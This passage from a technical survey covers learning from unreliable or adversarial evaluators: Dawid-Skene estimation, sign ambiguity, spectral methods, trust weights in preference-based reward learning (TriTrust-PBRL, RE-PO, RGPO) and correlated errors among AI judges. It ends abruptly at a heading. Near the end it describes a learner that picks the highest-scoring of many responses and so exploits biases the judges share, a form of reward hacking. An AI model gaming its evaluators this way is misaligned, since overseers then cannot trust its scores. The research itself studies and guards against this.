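In the example, evaluator 1 agrees with each of evaluators 2 and 3 on 58% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. So C₁₂ = C₁₃ = 0.16 and C₂₃ = 0.04, which gives m₁² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64. Then m₁ = ±0.8, so evaluator 1's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. By the same formula, m₂ and m₃ are each ±0.2.

The formula divides by C₂₃, so it becomes sensitive to sampling error when evaluators 2 and 3 are weak. With 1,000 items, the standard error of C₂₃ is about 0.03, almost as large as its true value of 0.04. Estimating evaluator 1's accuracy to within about 2 percentage points takes around 100,000 items. If evaluators 2 and 3 were right 80% of the time instead of 60%, about 1,000 items would be enough.

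Bonald and Combes prove that this sensitivity is unavoidable. Their algorithm estimates each evaluator's accuracy using the two other evaluators whose answers are most strongly correlated with each other. To estimate every m to within ε, it needs 1/(a⁴ε²) items, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where a measures how informative the weakest of these pairs is. No method can improve on this by more than such factors in the hardest cases.

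### The sign that agreement can't settle

Since C₁₂ and C₁₃ are positive, all three m's have the same sign. The accuracies are therefore either 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 with every right answer reversed. Both versions give the votes the same probabilities, so more data can't separate them. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, point out that separating them requires some assumption about the crowd. EM has the same *sign ambiguity*. It ends up with the version in which the majority tends to be right if it starts from the majority's answers, and with the reversed version if it starts from the opposite answers. Reward learning has this problem too, because reversing the reward and every trust weight leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

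This is where a reliable majority comes in, and papers define it differently. Bonald and Combes require the sum of the m's to be positive, so that average accuracy is above one half. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most evaluators are better than random. The two rules can conflict:

| Accuracies | Sum of the m's | Better than random | Rule that picks the right sign |
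|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | +0.4 | 1 of 3 | Positive sum |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.1 | −0.6 | 2 of 3 | Headcount |

With more than two possible answers, the data may show that there are five groups of items but not which group is "excellent" and which is "poor", and there are 120 ways to assign the five names. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, divide the evaluators into three groups and assume that, on average within each group, the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. The three sycophantic evaluators from before would violate this assumption, since they usually pick the agreeing response even when the correction is better. They would satisfy Parisi and colleagues' condition on *balanced accuracy* (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of item), since theirs is (30% + 95%)/2 = 62.5%.

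Bonald and Combes show that the sign may depend on very little evidence. They simulated 50 evaluators who each answered about a quarter of 10,000 items. Two were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and 46 were right about 51% of the time. The answers of the honest pair and the adversarial pair cancel out, so only the answers of the 46 near-guessers indicate which pair to believe. Majority voting was wrong on 47% of items, and EM with Zhang and colleagues' starting values was still wrong on 40% after ten rounds. Bonald and Combes' method, which sets the sign using the evaluator for whom the evidence is clearest, was wrong on 19%. The best possible error rate was 18%, even if every evaluator's accuracy were known.

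### Using all the agreements at once

*Spectral* methods combine the evidence from the many sets of three in a large panel. Since Cᵢⱼ = mᵢmⱼ, each row in a table of all the C's is a multiple of the same list of numbers, m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, except for the entry on the diagonal. Linear algebra can recover that list, up to its overall size and sign, as the table's *leading eigenvector*.

Parisi and colleagues extend this to evaluators who are better at recognising one answer than the other, using covariances instead of C's. The covariance of two evaluators' votes is the product of their m's times 1 − b². The m's are now computed from balanced accuracies, and b is the difference between the shares of the two answers. If 90% of items have the same right answer, b is 0.8 and the covariances shrink to 36% of their size in a balanced set. The estimation error falls with the square root of the number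 of items. Parisi and colleagues then use the estimated m's as vote weights, which approximate the best weights well when evaluators are only slightly better than chance. These weights would count evaluator 1's vote four times as much as evaluator 2's, whereas the exact ratio is 5.4.

Karger and colleagues reach a similar result by alternately updating item scores and evaluator weights. An item's score is the weighted sum of its votes, coded as +1 and −1. An evaluator's weight rises with each vote that matches the sign of an item's score and falls with each vote that doesn't. The weight given to an evaluator's vote on an item is computed only from their votes on other items, so a vote doesn't affect its own weight. Repeating the two updates amounts to computing a leading eigenvector, so this method, unlike EM, doesn't depend on a good starting guess.

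When items have more than two possible answers, agreement between pairs of evaluators is no longer enough, so Zhang and colleagues compare the answers of three groups of evaluators at a time. They use the result as the starting point for EM and prove that, with enough evaluators and items, a single round of EM gets every label right with high probability. *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013) uses similar decompositions to recover a wider family of models, which includes Dawid and Skene's as a special case.

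### How many labels does this take?

Karger and colleagues measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of m². If a tenth of the evaluators are perfect and the rest guess, q is 0.1. They prove that the number of labels per item needed to get the error rate below ε is proportional to (1/q) × ln(1/ε). In the worst case, majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/q², which is about ten times as many when q is 0.1, if the constants are similar.

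The constants in these proofs are loose. For q = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, any method that assigns all the items in advance needs at least about 20 labels per item in the worst case, but the proof guarantees success only with about 1,700.

Karger and colleagues' guarantee also requires each evaluator to label at least 1 + 1/q items, or 11 when q is 0.1. If evaluators label only a handful of items each, the number of labels needed per item again grows like 1/q². No weighting of evaluators does better than majority voting when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is below 1, where ℓ is the number of labels per item and r is the number of items per evaluator. The evidence for this threshold comes from simulations of several methods, including EM.

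Karger and colleagues tested the prediction with 28 paid online workers who compared colours in 50 items, taking the right answers from a standard measure of colour difference. They estimated q at 0.175, which put the predicted threshold at about 5 labels per item. Their method began to beat majority voting at about 8 labels per item.

If each worker appears only once, choosing adaptively which items to send out next doesn't change how the number of labels needed grows with 1/q in the worst case. A developer who can return to the same evaluators, such as AI judges, is better off because they can find the good ones and keep using them.

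The number of items required by Zhang and colleagues' guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of possible answers. Halving a measure of how well the groups distinguish the answers also multiplies the required number by about 8,000. Few real datasets could meet this requirement, so the theorem shows that recovery is possible in principle more than it explains success in practice.

For AI judges that rate answers on a scale, *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) needs less data because it uses the order of the ratings. On a ten-point scale, Dawid and Skene's matrix has 90 free probabilities per judge. Ahn's model has ten parameters per judge. One measures how strongly the judge's ratings follow quality, and the other nine are thresholds that describe how the judge uses the scale, including any leniency. One common test set has only 360 chatbot responses, which gives each judge four ratings for each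 of the 90 probabilities. Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's model needs several times as many items for the same accuracy. On three benchmarks, Ahn's scores also matched human ratings more closely than those of the other methods tested. But the model requires every judge's ratings to rise with quality, so it can give an adversarial judge less weight but can't reverse that judge's ratings.

### Does it beat majority voting on real data?

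Zhang and colleagues compared error rates on five datasets with known answers. The tasks were identifying birds, judging whether one sentence implies another (RTE), rating documents (TREC), identifying dog breeds, and rating web search results.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Labels per item | Labels per evaluator | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, spectral start | Karger and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
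| Bird | 2 | 39 | 108 | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| RTE | 2 | 10 | 49 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| TREC | 2 | 4.6 | 116 | 35% | 30% | 52% |
| Dog | 4 | 9 | 141 | 20% | 17% | 32% |
| Web | 5 | 6 | 88 | 27% | 16% | 43% |

Dawid and Skene's model performed best on all five datasets, and starting EM from the majority vote gave almost the same results as starting it from the spectral estimate. Karger and colleagues' method is close to optimal in theory but did worse than majority vote on four of the datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real data don't meet the method's idealised assumptions.

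Bonald and Combes got less encouraging results on six datasets, four of which Zhang and colleagues had also used. After they removed evaluators with fewer than ten labels and reduced every task to two answers, only Bird and Web showed clear gains over majority voting. Ten rounds of EM from Zhang and colleagues' starting values gave error rates of 28% on Bird and 16% on RTE, both worse than majority voting. Implementation details may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues ran EM until it converged and kept the estimated probabilities away from zero. If so, the method is hard to trust when there are no known answers to check it against.

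One of the failures looks like a sign error. Bonald and Combes measured an 89% error rate for other researchers' spectral method on the RTE dataset, so reversing all its answers would have made it 89% accurate. Zhang and colleagues report a 9% error rate for the same method on the same dataset. The method apparently recovered the structure in the votes both times, but with the answers reversed in Bonald and Combes' test.

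### What the proofs assume

The proofs require that each item has a right answer. Huang and colleagues assume a "latent true preference" for every pair of responses, though they describe it as a statistical summary of conflicting views rather than the one correct judgement. The calculation is the same under either reading. If six evaluators always prefer short answers and four always prefer long ones, the model fits the data perfectly with the six always right and the four always wrong.

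Evaluators' errors must also be independent given the true label, because the model treats any agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy, even when evaluators share a mistake. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that a version of EM for Dawid and Skene's model learns at close to the best possible rate when the model is right. It also warns that the method is sensitive to a wrong model, whereas majority voting is robust.

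The three-evaluator formula requires each evaluator's accuracy to be the same across items with the same right answer. Suppose three evaluators are each right on 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, and half the items are hard, so their true accuracy is 70%. The value of C for each pair is 0.64 on easy items and 0 on hard ones, or 0.32 overall, so the formula gives m = 0.57 and an accuracy of 78%. It overestimates their accuracy because they tend to be right on the same items, even though none of them copies another.

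Finally, the majority must lean towards the truth, in one of the senses above. The learner can't confirm this from the votes, so it needs either an assumption or outside evidence, such as the small set of verified labels that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses to calibrate AI judges. Karger and colleagues instead justify the assumption by defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. Evaluators are then right on average by definition, but the method recovers only the crowd's opinion.

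## How are trust weights built into reward learning, and do they help?

Dawid and Skene's method works on a fixed list of items. A learner produces new behaviour as it trains, and it needs a reward function that also covers behaviour nobody has judged. Researchers therefore estimate evaluators' reliability as part of training.

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced an early method called Advise. A trainer watches the learner and calls its actions right or wrong, and C is the probability that a verdict is correct. Each "right" multiplies the odds of that action against any other by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same factor. If C is 0.8, the factor is 4, so three "rights" and one "wrong" multiply the odds by 4² = 16. The learner then multiplies the resulting probabilities by those from its own experience.

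Advise handles only one trainer and needs C in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) removed both limits by estimating each trainer's C with expectation–maximisation during training. In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all eight estimates converged to the true values. A lone trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner reversed the less accurate trainer's verdicts. When the learner instead assumed C = 0.8 for everyone, bad trainers severely harmed learning.

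Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, applied a similar idea to one-step problems in which experts recommend actions. Their method, CLUE, scores an expert as (x + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of recommendations and x is how many of them the learner judges correct from its own reward estimates. In simulations, an expert who was always wrong did no harm, and seven experts with reliabilities from 0 to 1 helped more than a single perfect one. CLUE ranked the seven correctly but scored them too close to the middle, giving 0.82 to the perfect expert and 0.11 to the one who was always wrong. This is probably because the learner grades early advice before it knows the problem well.

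All these learners receive the true reward from their environment, so they can check whose feedback is right. They could not do this if their only reward came from evaluators.

### A trust weight for each evaluator

TriTrust-PBRL addresses this harder case. Evaluators compare short runs of a simulated robot. A neural network gives each step a reward, and R is the sum over a run. Hosseini and colleagues model the choice of evaluator k as

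P(k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ × ΔR)

where ΔR = R(A) − R(B), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the network and the trust weights αₖ together by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that makes the recorded choices more probable. For a single comparison, the nudge to αₖ is proportional to

(y − σ(αₖΔR)) × ΔR

where y is 1 if the evaluator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The weight rises when an evaluator picks the higher-reward run more often than the model expects, and pairs with a large reward difference count for more.

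Take the earlier example in which A beats B by 2, so that reliable, random and adversarial evaluators pick A 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. If the network has already learned the true reward, the average nudges are:

| Evaluator | If α is now 0 | If α is now 0.5 | If α is now 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | +0.76 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | −0.46 | −0.76 |
| Adversarial | −0.76 | −1.22 | −1.52 |

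On average, and with a fixed reward, the reliable evaluator's weight stops moving at 1, the random evaluator's at 0 and the adversary's at −1. In real training, each step uses a small random batch of labels and the reward changes along with the weights, so Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the weights must converge.

### Why reversing everything changes nothing

Now suppose the network has learned the exact opposite of the true reward. ΔR is −2 for the same pair, so the reliable and adversarial evaluators swap rows in the table, while the random evaluator's row stays the same. The weights become −1 for the reliable evaluator and +1 for the adversary. The fit is just as good, since −1 × −2 = 1 × 2. This is the sign ambiguity again, and a robot trained on the reversed reward learns to do the opposite of its task.

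In TriTrust-PBRL, initialization determines the sign of the learned reward. Every evaluator starts with the same trust, and the network starts by giving every run a reward of zero. Because the reward difference between runs, ΔR, is zero, the trust weights don't change at first. The network, meanwhile, takes an ordinary Bradley–Terry step in which all labels count equally, so the side with more labels sets the direction. Evaluators who agree with the emerging ranking then gain trust, which strengthens that ranking.

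This first step sums over labels rather than evaluators, so an evaluator who supplies more labels, or whose choices are further from chance, has more influence. One decisive adversary could therefore outweigh two hesitant honest evaluators. The main tests don't show this, because their reliable and adversarial evaluators were equally decisive.

### What the comparisons can determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the sign is the only important thing left open if the comparisons overlap enough. Their theorem has two conditions:

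- A chain of compared pairs connects any two runs.
- A chain of shared comparisons connects any two evaluators whose trust isn't zero. Two evaluators share a comparison if both judged the same pair, and the two runs in it must differ in reward.

In that case, if a solution with rewards R and weights α predicts the same choice probabilities as another solution, the other has rewards aR + b and weights α/a, for some constants a ≠ 0 and b.

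The proof starts from the fact that an evaluator's choice probabilities determine only the product of the weight α and the reward difference ΔR. If evaluator 1 picks A over B 88% of the time, the product is 2, which could mean a weight of 1 and a difference of 2, or a weight of −0.5 and a difference of −4. Each evaluator's choices therefore determine the reward differences up to an unknown factor. When evaluator 2 judges the same pair, the reward difference is the same for both, so they must share the factor. Chains of shared comparisons extend this to the whole panel, so every evaluator has the same factor. If the largest weight must have size 1, the factor can only be 1 or −1.

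The robot experiments don't meet the second condition, because each evaluator judged a private set of pairs. Without shared pairs, the proof allows each evaluator a separate factor, and so a separate sign. Only the common network links the evaluators, since fitting one evaluator's labels also changes the rewards of runs that others judged. Hosseini and colleagues stress that this link helps the optimisation but guarantees nothing. It should work best when the reward depends on a few features in a simple way, because each evaluator's labels may then be enough to determine the features' importance up to sign and scale. A large network trained on few labels can fit them in many more ways.

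### Keeping the weights in bounds

Multiplying all rewards by 10 and dividing all weights by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged, so raw weights can drift. TriTrust-PBRL passes the raw weights through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, then divides each result by the largest absolute value among them. Raw weights of 2, 2, 0.1 and −1.5 become 1, 1, 0.10 and −0.94.

The method also splits the training loss in two:

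- The *reward loss* updates the network while the trust weights stay fixed. It multiplies each evaluator's labels by an extra factor proportional to the size of that evaluator's trust.
- The *trust loss* updates the trust weights while the rewards stay fixed, without the extra factor.

In the example, the extra factors are 1.31, 1.31, 0.14 and 1.23. Combined with the weights already in the formula, they reduce the nearly random evaluator's influence on the reward to about 1% of a fully trusted evaluator's. The adversary keeps most of its influence, but in the opposite direction. If a single loss were used to learn both the reward and the trust weights, training could lower it by shifting trust away from evaluators whose labels are hard to predict.

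The extra factor improved performance in an experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, who trained a simulated walking robot with two reliable, two random and one adversarial evaluator. The complete method scored about 950, while a version without the factor levelled off at about 550.

### Which sign does the method pick?

Hosseini and colleagues first ran a test without robots to isolate the effect of the choice of sign. They generated 500 artificial runs of 50 steps each, described each step with 16 numbers, and set a hidden true reward. Each of four evaluators judged its own set of 256 pairs. A trial counted as correct if the learned rewards correlated above 0.5 with the true ones. The table shows the share of correct trials out of 200 for each panel.

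| Panel | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero, the method followed the majority every time, even when the majority was adversarial. With three reliable evaluators and one adversary, the average weight was 0.84 for the reliable evaluators and −0.84 for the adversary.

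With a large random start, the method tended to go against the majority of evaluators rather than pick a direction at random, which would have put the last column close to 50%. This is probably because the trust weights overshoot zero. While the reward is still random, every evaluator's labels look random too, so all the trust weights move towards zero. They start at only 0.01, so a single step can carry them all below zero, and the network then learns the opposite of what most evaluators say. Smaller random starts were much safer. The typical initial difference between runs was 1.4 for the table's large start. When it was 0.5, about what a standard untrained network would give, at least 92% of trials were correct for every panel with more reliable than adversarial evaluators.

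A larger test ran 100 trials on each of the 66 possible mixes of reliable, random and adversarial evaluators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method was right about 99% of the time on average when reliable evaluators outnumbered adversarial ones. It was near chance when the numbers were equal and picked the reversed reward when there were more adversaries. Random evaluators made little difference except close to a tie. A *reliable majority* here therefore means more reliable evaluators than adversarial ones, so four reliable evaluators out of ten could be enough.

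The weights also reflected how consistent an adversary was. An adversary who reversed every judgement but was less decisive got a smaller negative weight. One who was adversarial half the time and reliable otherwise got a weight near zero, and one who was adversarial a quarter of the time got a slightly positive weight.

These tests favour the method in two ways. The learner fitted the same 16-number formula that generated the true reward, so each evaluator's 256 labels could largely determine that reward even without shared pairs. Most of the simulated evaluators also made exactly the kind of errors the model assumes.

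### Does it produce better robots?

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with three reliable evaluators and one adversary, ten times per task. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with three methods that ignore who gave each label:

- PEBBLE, the standard method on which TriTrust-PBRL builds, weights all labels equally.
- RIME filters labels one by one.
- MCP blends labelled comparisons to soften the effect of wrong ones.

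The experiments also included an "oracle" trained directly on the true reward. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time and the oracle 100%. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, close to the oracle's score, while RIME, the best of the other three, scored at most 570. When a random evaluator replaced the adversary, every method learned the sweeping task and the gaps narrowed.

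None of the three rival methods can reverse or ignore an adversary, so the comparison with them doesn't show that reversing is better than ignoring. A test on the walking robot comes closer to showing this. With 500 comparisons from two reliable and three random evaluators, the robot scored 263. Replacing one random evaluator with an adversary raised the score to 533, which suggests that the method extracted useful information from the reversed labels. The same swap helped in three of the four pairs of panels where it could be tested, but each score averages only five training runs, and the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

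No human evaluator took part in any of these experiments. The evidence on real annotators comes from language models.

### RE-PO: how likely is each label to be right?

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of a response as a constant times ln(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities the model assigns to the response now and before training. Putting these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula gives p, the model's current estimate of the probability that the chosen response is truly better. Ordinary DPO pushes p towards 1 for every label.

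Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, add a reliability ηₖ for each annotator, the probability that annotator k reports the true preference. The probability of the recorded label is then

ηₖp + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p)

η describes a different kind of unreliability from a trust weight, α. An evaluator with α = 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 6. For an evaluator with η = 0.8, the figures are 64% and 80%. A trust weight therefore suits people who struggle with close calls, while η suits people who sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is clear. Hosseini and colleagues tried the η version on their walking robot. This version reached about 850, compared with 950 for trust weights, and later fell to about 700. However, their simulated evaluators followed the trust-weight formula, which gave trust weights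 an advantage.

RE-PO estimates η with expectation–maximisation. It first calculates the probability that each label is correct,

w = ηₖp / (ηₖp + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p))

and then trains the model with the loss −[w ln p + (1 − w) ln(1 − p)], which pushes p towards w instead of towards 1. The new ηₖ is the average w over annotator k's labels, smoothed from batch to batch. For an annotator with η = 0.9, this works out as follows:

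| Model's p for the chosen response | w | Push towards the label, ordinary DPO (1 − p) | Push towards the label, RE-PO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Ordinary DPO updates most strongly on the labels that the model rates least likely, and RE-PO largely removes this effect. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of the update, but by their formula this happens only if η is below one half. For any annotator with η above one half, w is larger than p, so even a suspicious label still moves the model slightly toward that label.

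Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate of η converges to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, given unlimited data and a language model whose probabilities already match the true preferences exactly. In practice, the model has to learn those preferences from the same annotators whose reliability is being estimated, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could come to treat wrong labels as correct if the model starts out badly misaligned. They avoid this by starting from models that already give good answers and by assuming at first that annotators are right more often than not.

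They also checked the estimates in a simulation. They copied a preference dataset for one or two artificial annotators, flipped a known share of the labels and measured true reliability against GPT-4o's judgements. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones as the noise increased.

### RGPO: how much do reliable annotators agree?

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, needs several annotators to judge the same pair. It estimates reliability before training, using the three-category version of Dawid and Skene's model described earlier. It then drops every pair whose most probable answer is a tie and trains on the most probable winner of each remaining pair.

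RGPO also gives each pair a weight that depends on how far the annotators agree. Each annotator's reliability score is their average probability of answering correctly across the three categories. Let P be the share of votes for one response, leaving out ties and counting each vote in proportion to the annotator's score. The weight is

½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

where H = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the *entropy* of the vote, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the vote is evenly split. RGPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by this weight. With four equally reliable annotators, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote, 0.59 for three against one and 0.50 for two against two. Disputed pairs therefore count for less, but even an evenly split pair that stays in the data counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

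The only convergence guarantee is that the reliability estimates reach a local optimum. Huang and colleagues prove nothing about the language model that results.

### Results with real annotators

The main benchmark for both methods is AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The table gives each model's win rate, corrected for answer length. Every trained model in the table uses DPO, with or without one of the two methods.

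| Method | Training data | Model | Before training | DPO alone | DPO with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3 8B | 29.7 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 29.7 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
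| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 |

The methods helped in every row, but only the MultiPref rows use the true identities of the 227 human annotators. The UltraFeedback datasets don't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. With only one annotator, there are no sources for RE-PO to compare, so its largest gain, of 7 points, comes entirely from judging labels one by one.

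That gain also depends on the starting value of η. RE-PO scored 35.5 when η started at 0.9, a gain of 7 points, but only 30.9 to 31.4 when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, a gain of 2 to 3 points. Across DPO and three related training methods, RE-PO's gains on these datasets ranged from 1.3 to 7.0 points. Label smoothing, a much simpler remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method.

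On MultiPref, RE-PO could estimate a separate η for each of the 227 annotators, and it gained 3.0 and 4.4 points. The gains were similar (2.7 and 4.1 points) when a different AI model judged the answers. Cao and colleagues didn't compare this with a version that gives all annotators the same η, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from estimating η separately.

Huang and colleagues provide more evidence on where the gains come from. For Llama on MultiPref, plain DPO scored 35.6 and the full method scored 38.3. The score fell to 37.5 without the agreement weights and to 35.8 without the reliability estimates, so the estimates account for most of the gain. However, they also raised the share of pairs that are treated as ties and dropped from training from 12% to 29%. The benefit could come from removing unclear pairs as much as from trusting the more reliable annotators.

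As a check, they ran DPO without the annotations that annotators had said they were unsure about, which gave 36.1. But this removed only 4% of annotations, far fewer than RGPO removes. A fairer test would drop as many closely contested pairs as RGPO does while counting every annotator equally.

RGPO helped most where ordinary training had badly hurt the model. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with a method called SimPO lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised the score to 26.1%, still well below its score before this training. RGPO improved the Arena-Hard score in ten of the twelve combinations of data, model and training method, and slightly lowered it in the other two.

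HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators either, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the data as a stand-in. The six positions did differ in how they scored answers, but each may include annotations from many people, so a position's reliability score doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

Even with real identities, the scores are hard to interpret. On MultiPref, RE-PO gave most annotators a reliability close to 1, while the same pool averaged 0.65 under RGPO. The scales differ because RGPO includes ties, so random guessing would score about 0.33 instead of 0.5. RE-PO's scores also moved closer to 1 when η started higher. Huang and colleagues traced their lowest scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score may reflect a lack of data rather than poor judgement.

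The benchmarks use an AI judge, which is also an evaluator and may be biased, so a higher score means closer agreement with that judge but not necessarily a higher true reward.

### What one number can't express

A trust weight can strengthen, weaken or reverse an evaluator's judgements, but it does the same to all of them, while a taste for flattery affects only some. Suppose an evaluator adds 3 to the score of any response that agrees with the user and is otherwise reliable. In half of the pairs, neither response agrees with the user and the better one scores 2 higher, so the evaluator picks it 88% of the time. In the other half, a correction is truly better than an agreeing response by 1, but the bonus makes it score 2 lower, so the evaluator picks it only 12% of the time.

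Even if the learner knows the true reward, the trust weight that fits these choices best is about 0.31. With that weight, the model predicts that the evaluator will pick the better response 65% of the time in the first half and 58% in the second, and both predictions are wrong. It underweights the evaluator's sound judgements and still counts the flattered ones as weak evidence for agreement. If four-fifths of the pairs involved flattery, the best weight would be about −0.4, and the method would reverse the sound judgements along with the flattered ones. RE-PO's η has the same limitation, because it assumes that an annotator is equally likely to misreport any preference.

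In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how well a single number can represent a systematic bias. Their *rationality coefficient* β plays the same role as a trust weight but can't be negative. A high β describes someone who nearly always makes the best choice, and β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random. They first calibrated β on feedback that a person gave while pursuing a reward the learner already knew, then used it to infer an unknown reward from new feedback.

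In simulated grid worlds, they compared fitting β with using a fixed β of 1 and with an oracle given the exact form of the bias. Simulated people demonstrated the task to the learner by moving through the grid. Fitting β reduced regret when these people were short-sighted, or when they cared mainly about the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help when they were too optimistic about their chances of a good outcome. In many cases, fitting β still did much worse than the oracle.

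The optimists' best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another, so a value from calibration didn't fit the new task. Even a good fit didn't guarantee that the learner had found the right reward. For extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and the model matched their behaviour closely, but nearly every candidate reward explained that behaviour equally well.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that trusting people too much does more harm than trusting them too little. If someone picks an option whose reward is lower by 2, the model gives that choice a probability of 12% when β is 1 but only 0.2% when β is 3. At the higher β, a single mistake counts heavily against the true reward. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped when they steered through the grid with slippery controls. It made little difference when they only compared two routes, because they made few mistakes.

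A model could give each evaluator a second number, such as a bonus for longer answers, but the developers would first have to suspect that length affects the evaluators' judgments. Even then, they could use the comparisons to estimate only how evaluators differ in their preference for length, because the model could treat any preference they all share as part of the reward.

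## What happens when evaluators make the same mistakes?

Estimating reliability from agreement works only if evaluators' errors are independent given the right answer, a condition called *conditional independence*. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that, for people who label texts, this means errors must come from slips or inattention rather than biases related to the content. The condition fails when several evaluators share a taste for long or flattering answers, or when a question misleads everyone.

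### How many votes is a panel worth?

Suppose k evaluators each make errors with variance σ², and let φ be the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. For right-or-wrong judgements, an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If φ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, the evaluators always err together. The panel's average error has variance

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k

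The first term in the brackets comes from the evaluators' individual errors and the second from the k(k − 1) ways of pairing them. A panel of n independent evaluators would have a variance of σ²/n. The two panels are equally precise when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This n is the *effective number of votes*. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/φ and can never exceed it.

| Average correlation φ | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 100 evaluators | No limit |
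|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Averaging the scores of evaluators who share biases still reduces random noise, which can make the panel look trustworthy. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Their average is steadier than one evaluator's score but hardly more accurate, because averaging cuts the noise to 29% of one evaluator's but removes only about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

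Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal the problem either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging over a large panel removes the judge-specific part, which is the only part that makes judges disagree, but leaves the shared part. They prove that scores alone can't reveal the shared part, because the scores would be the same if a response were better by some amount h and every judge underrated it by h more.

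A learner that searches for high scores makes the shared error worse. Suppose a learner generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, and ignoring errors that are the same for every response, the panel overrates the chosen response by up to √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's average error. That is 2.1 standard deviations for 10 responses and 3.7 for 1,000. Adding judges can reduce the standard deviation, but not below the part that comes from errors the judges share.

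### Nine judges, two effective votes

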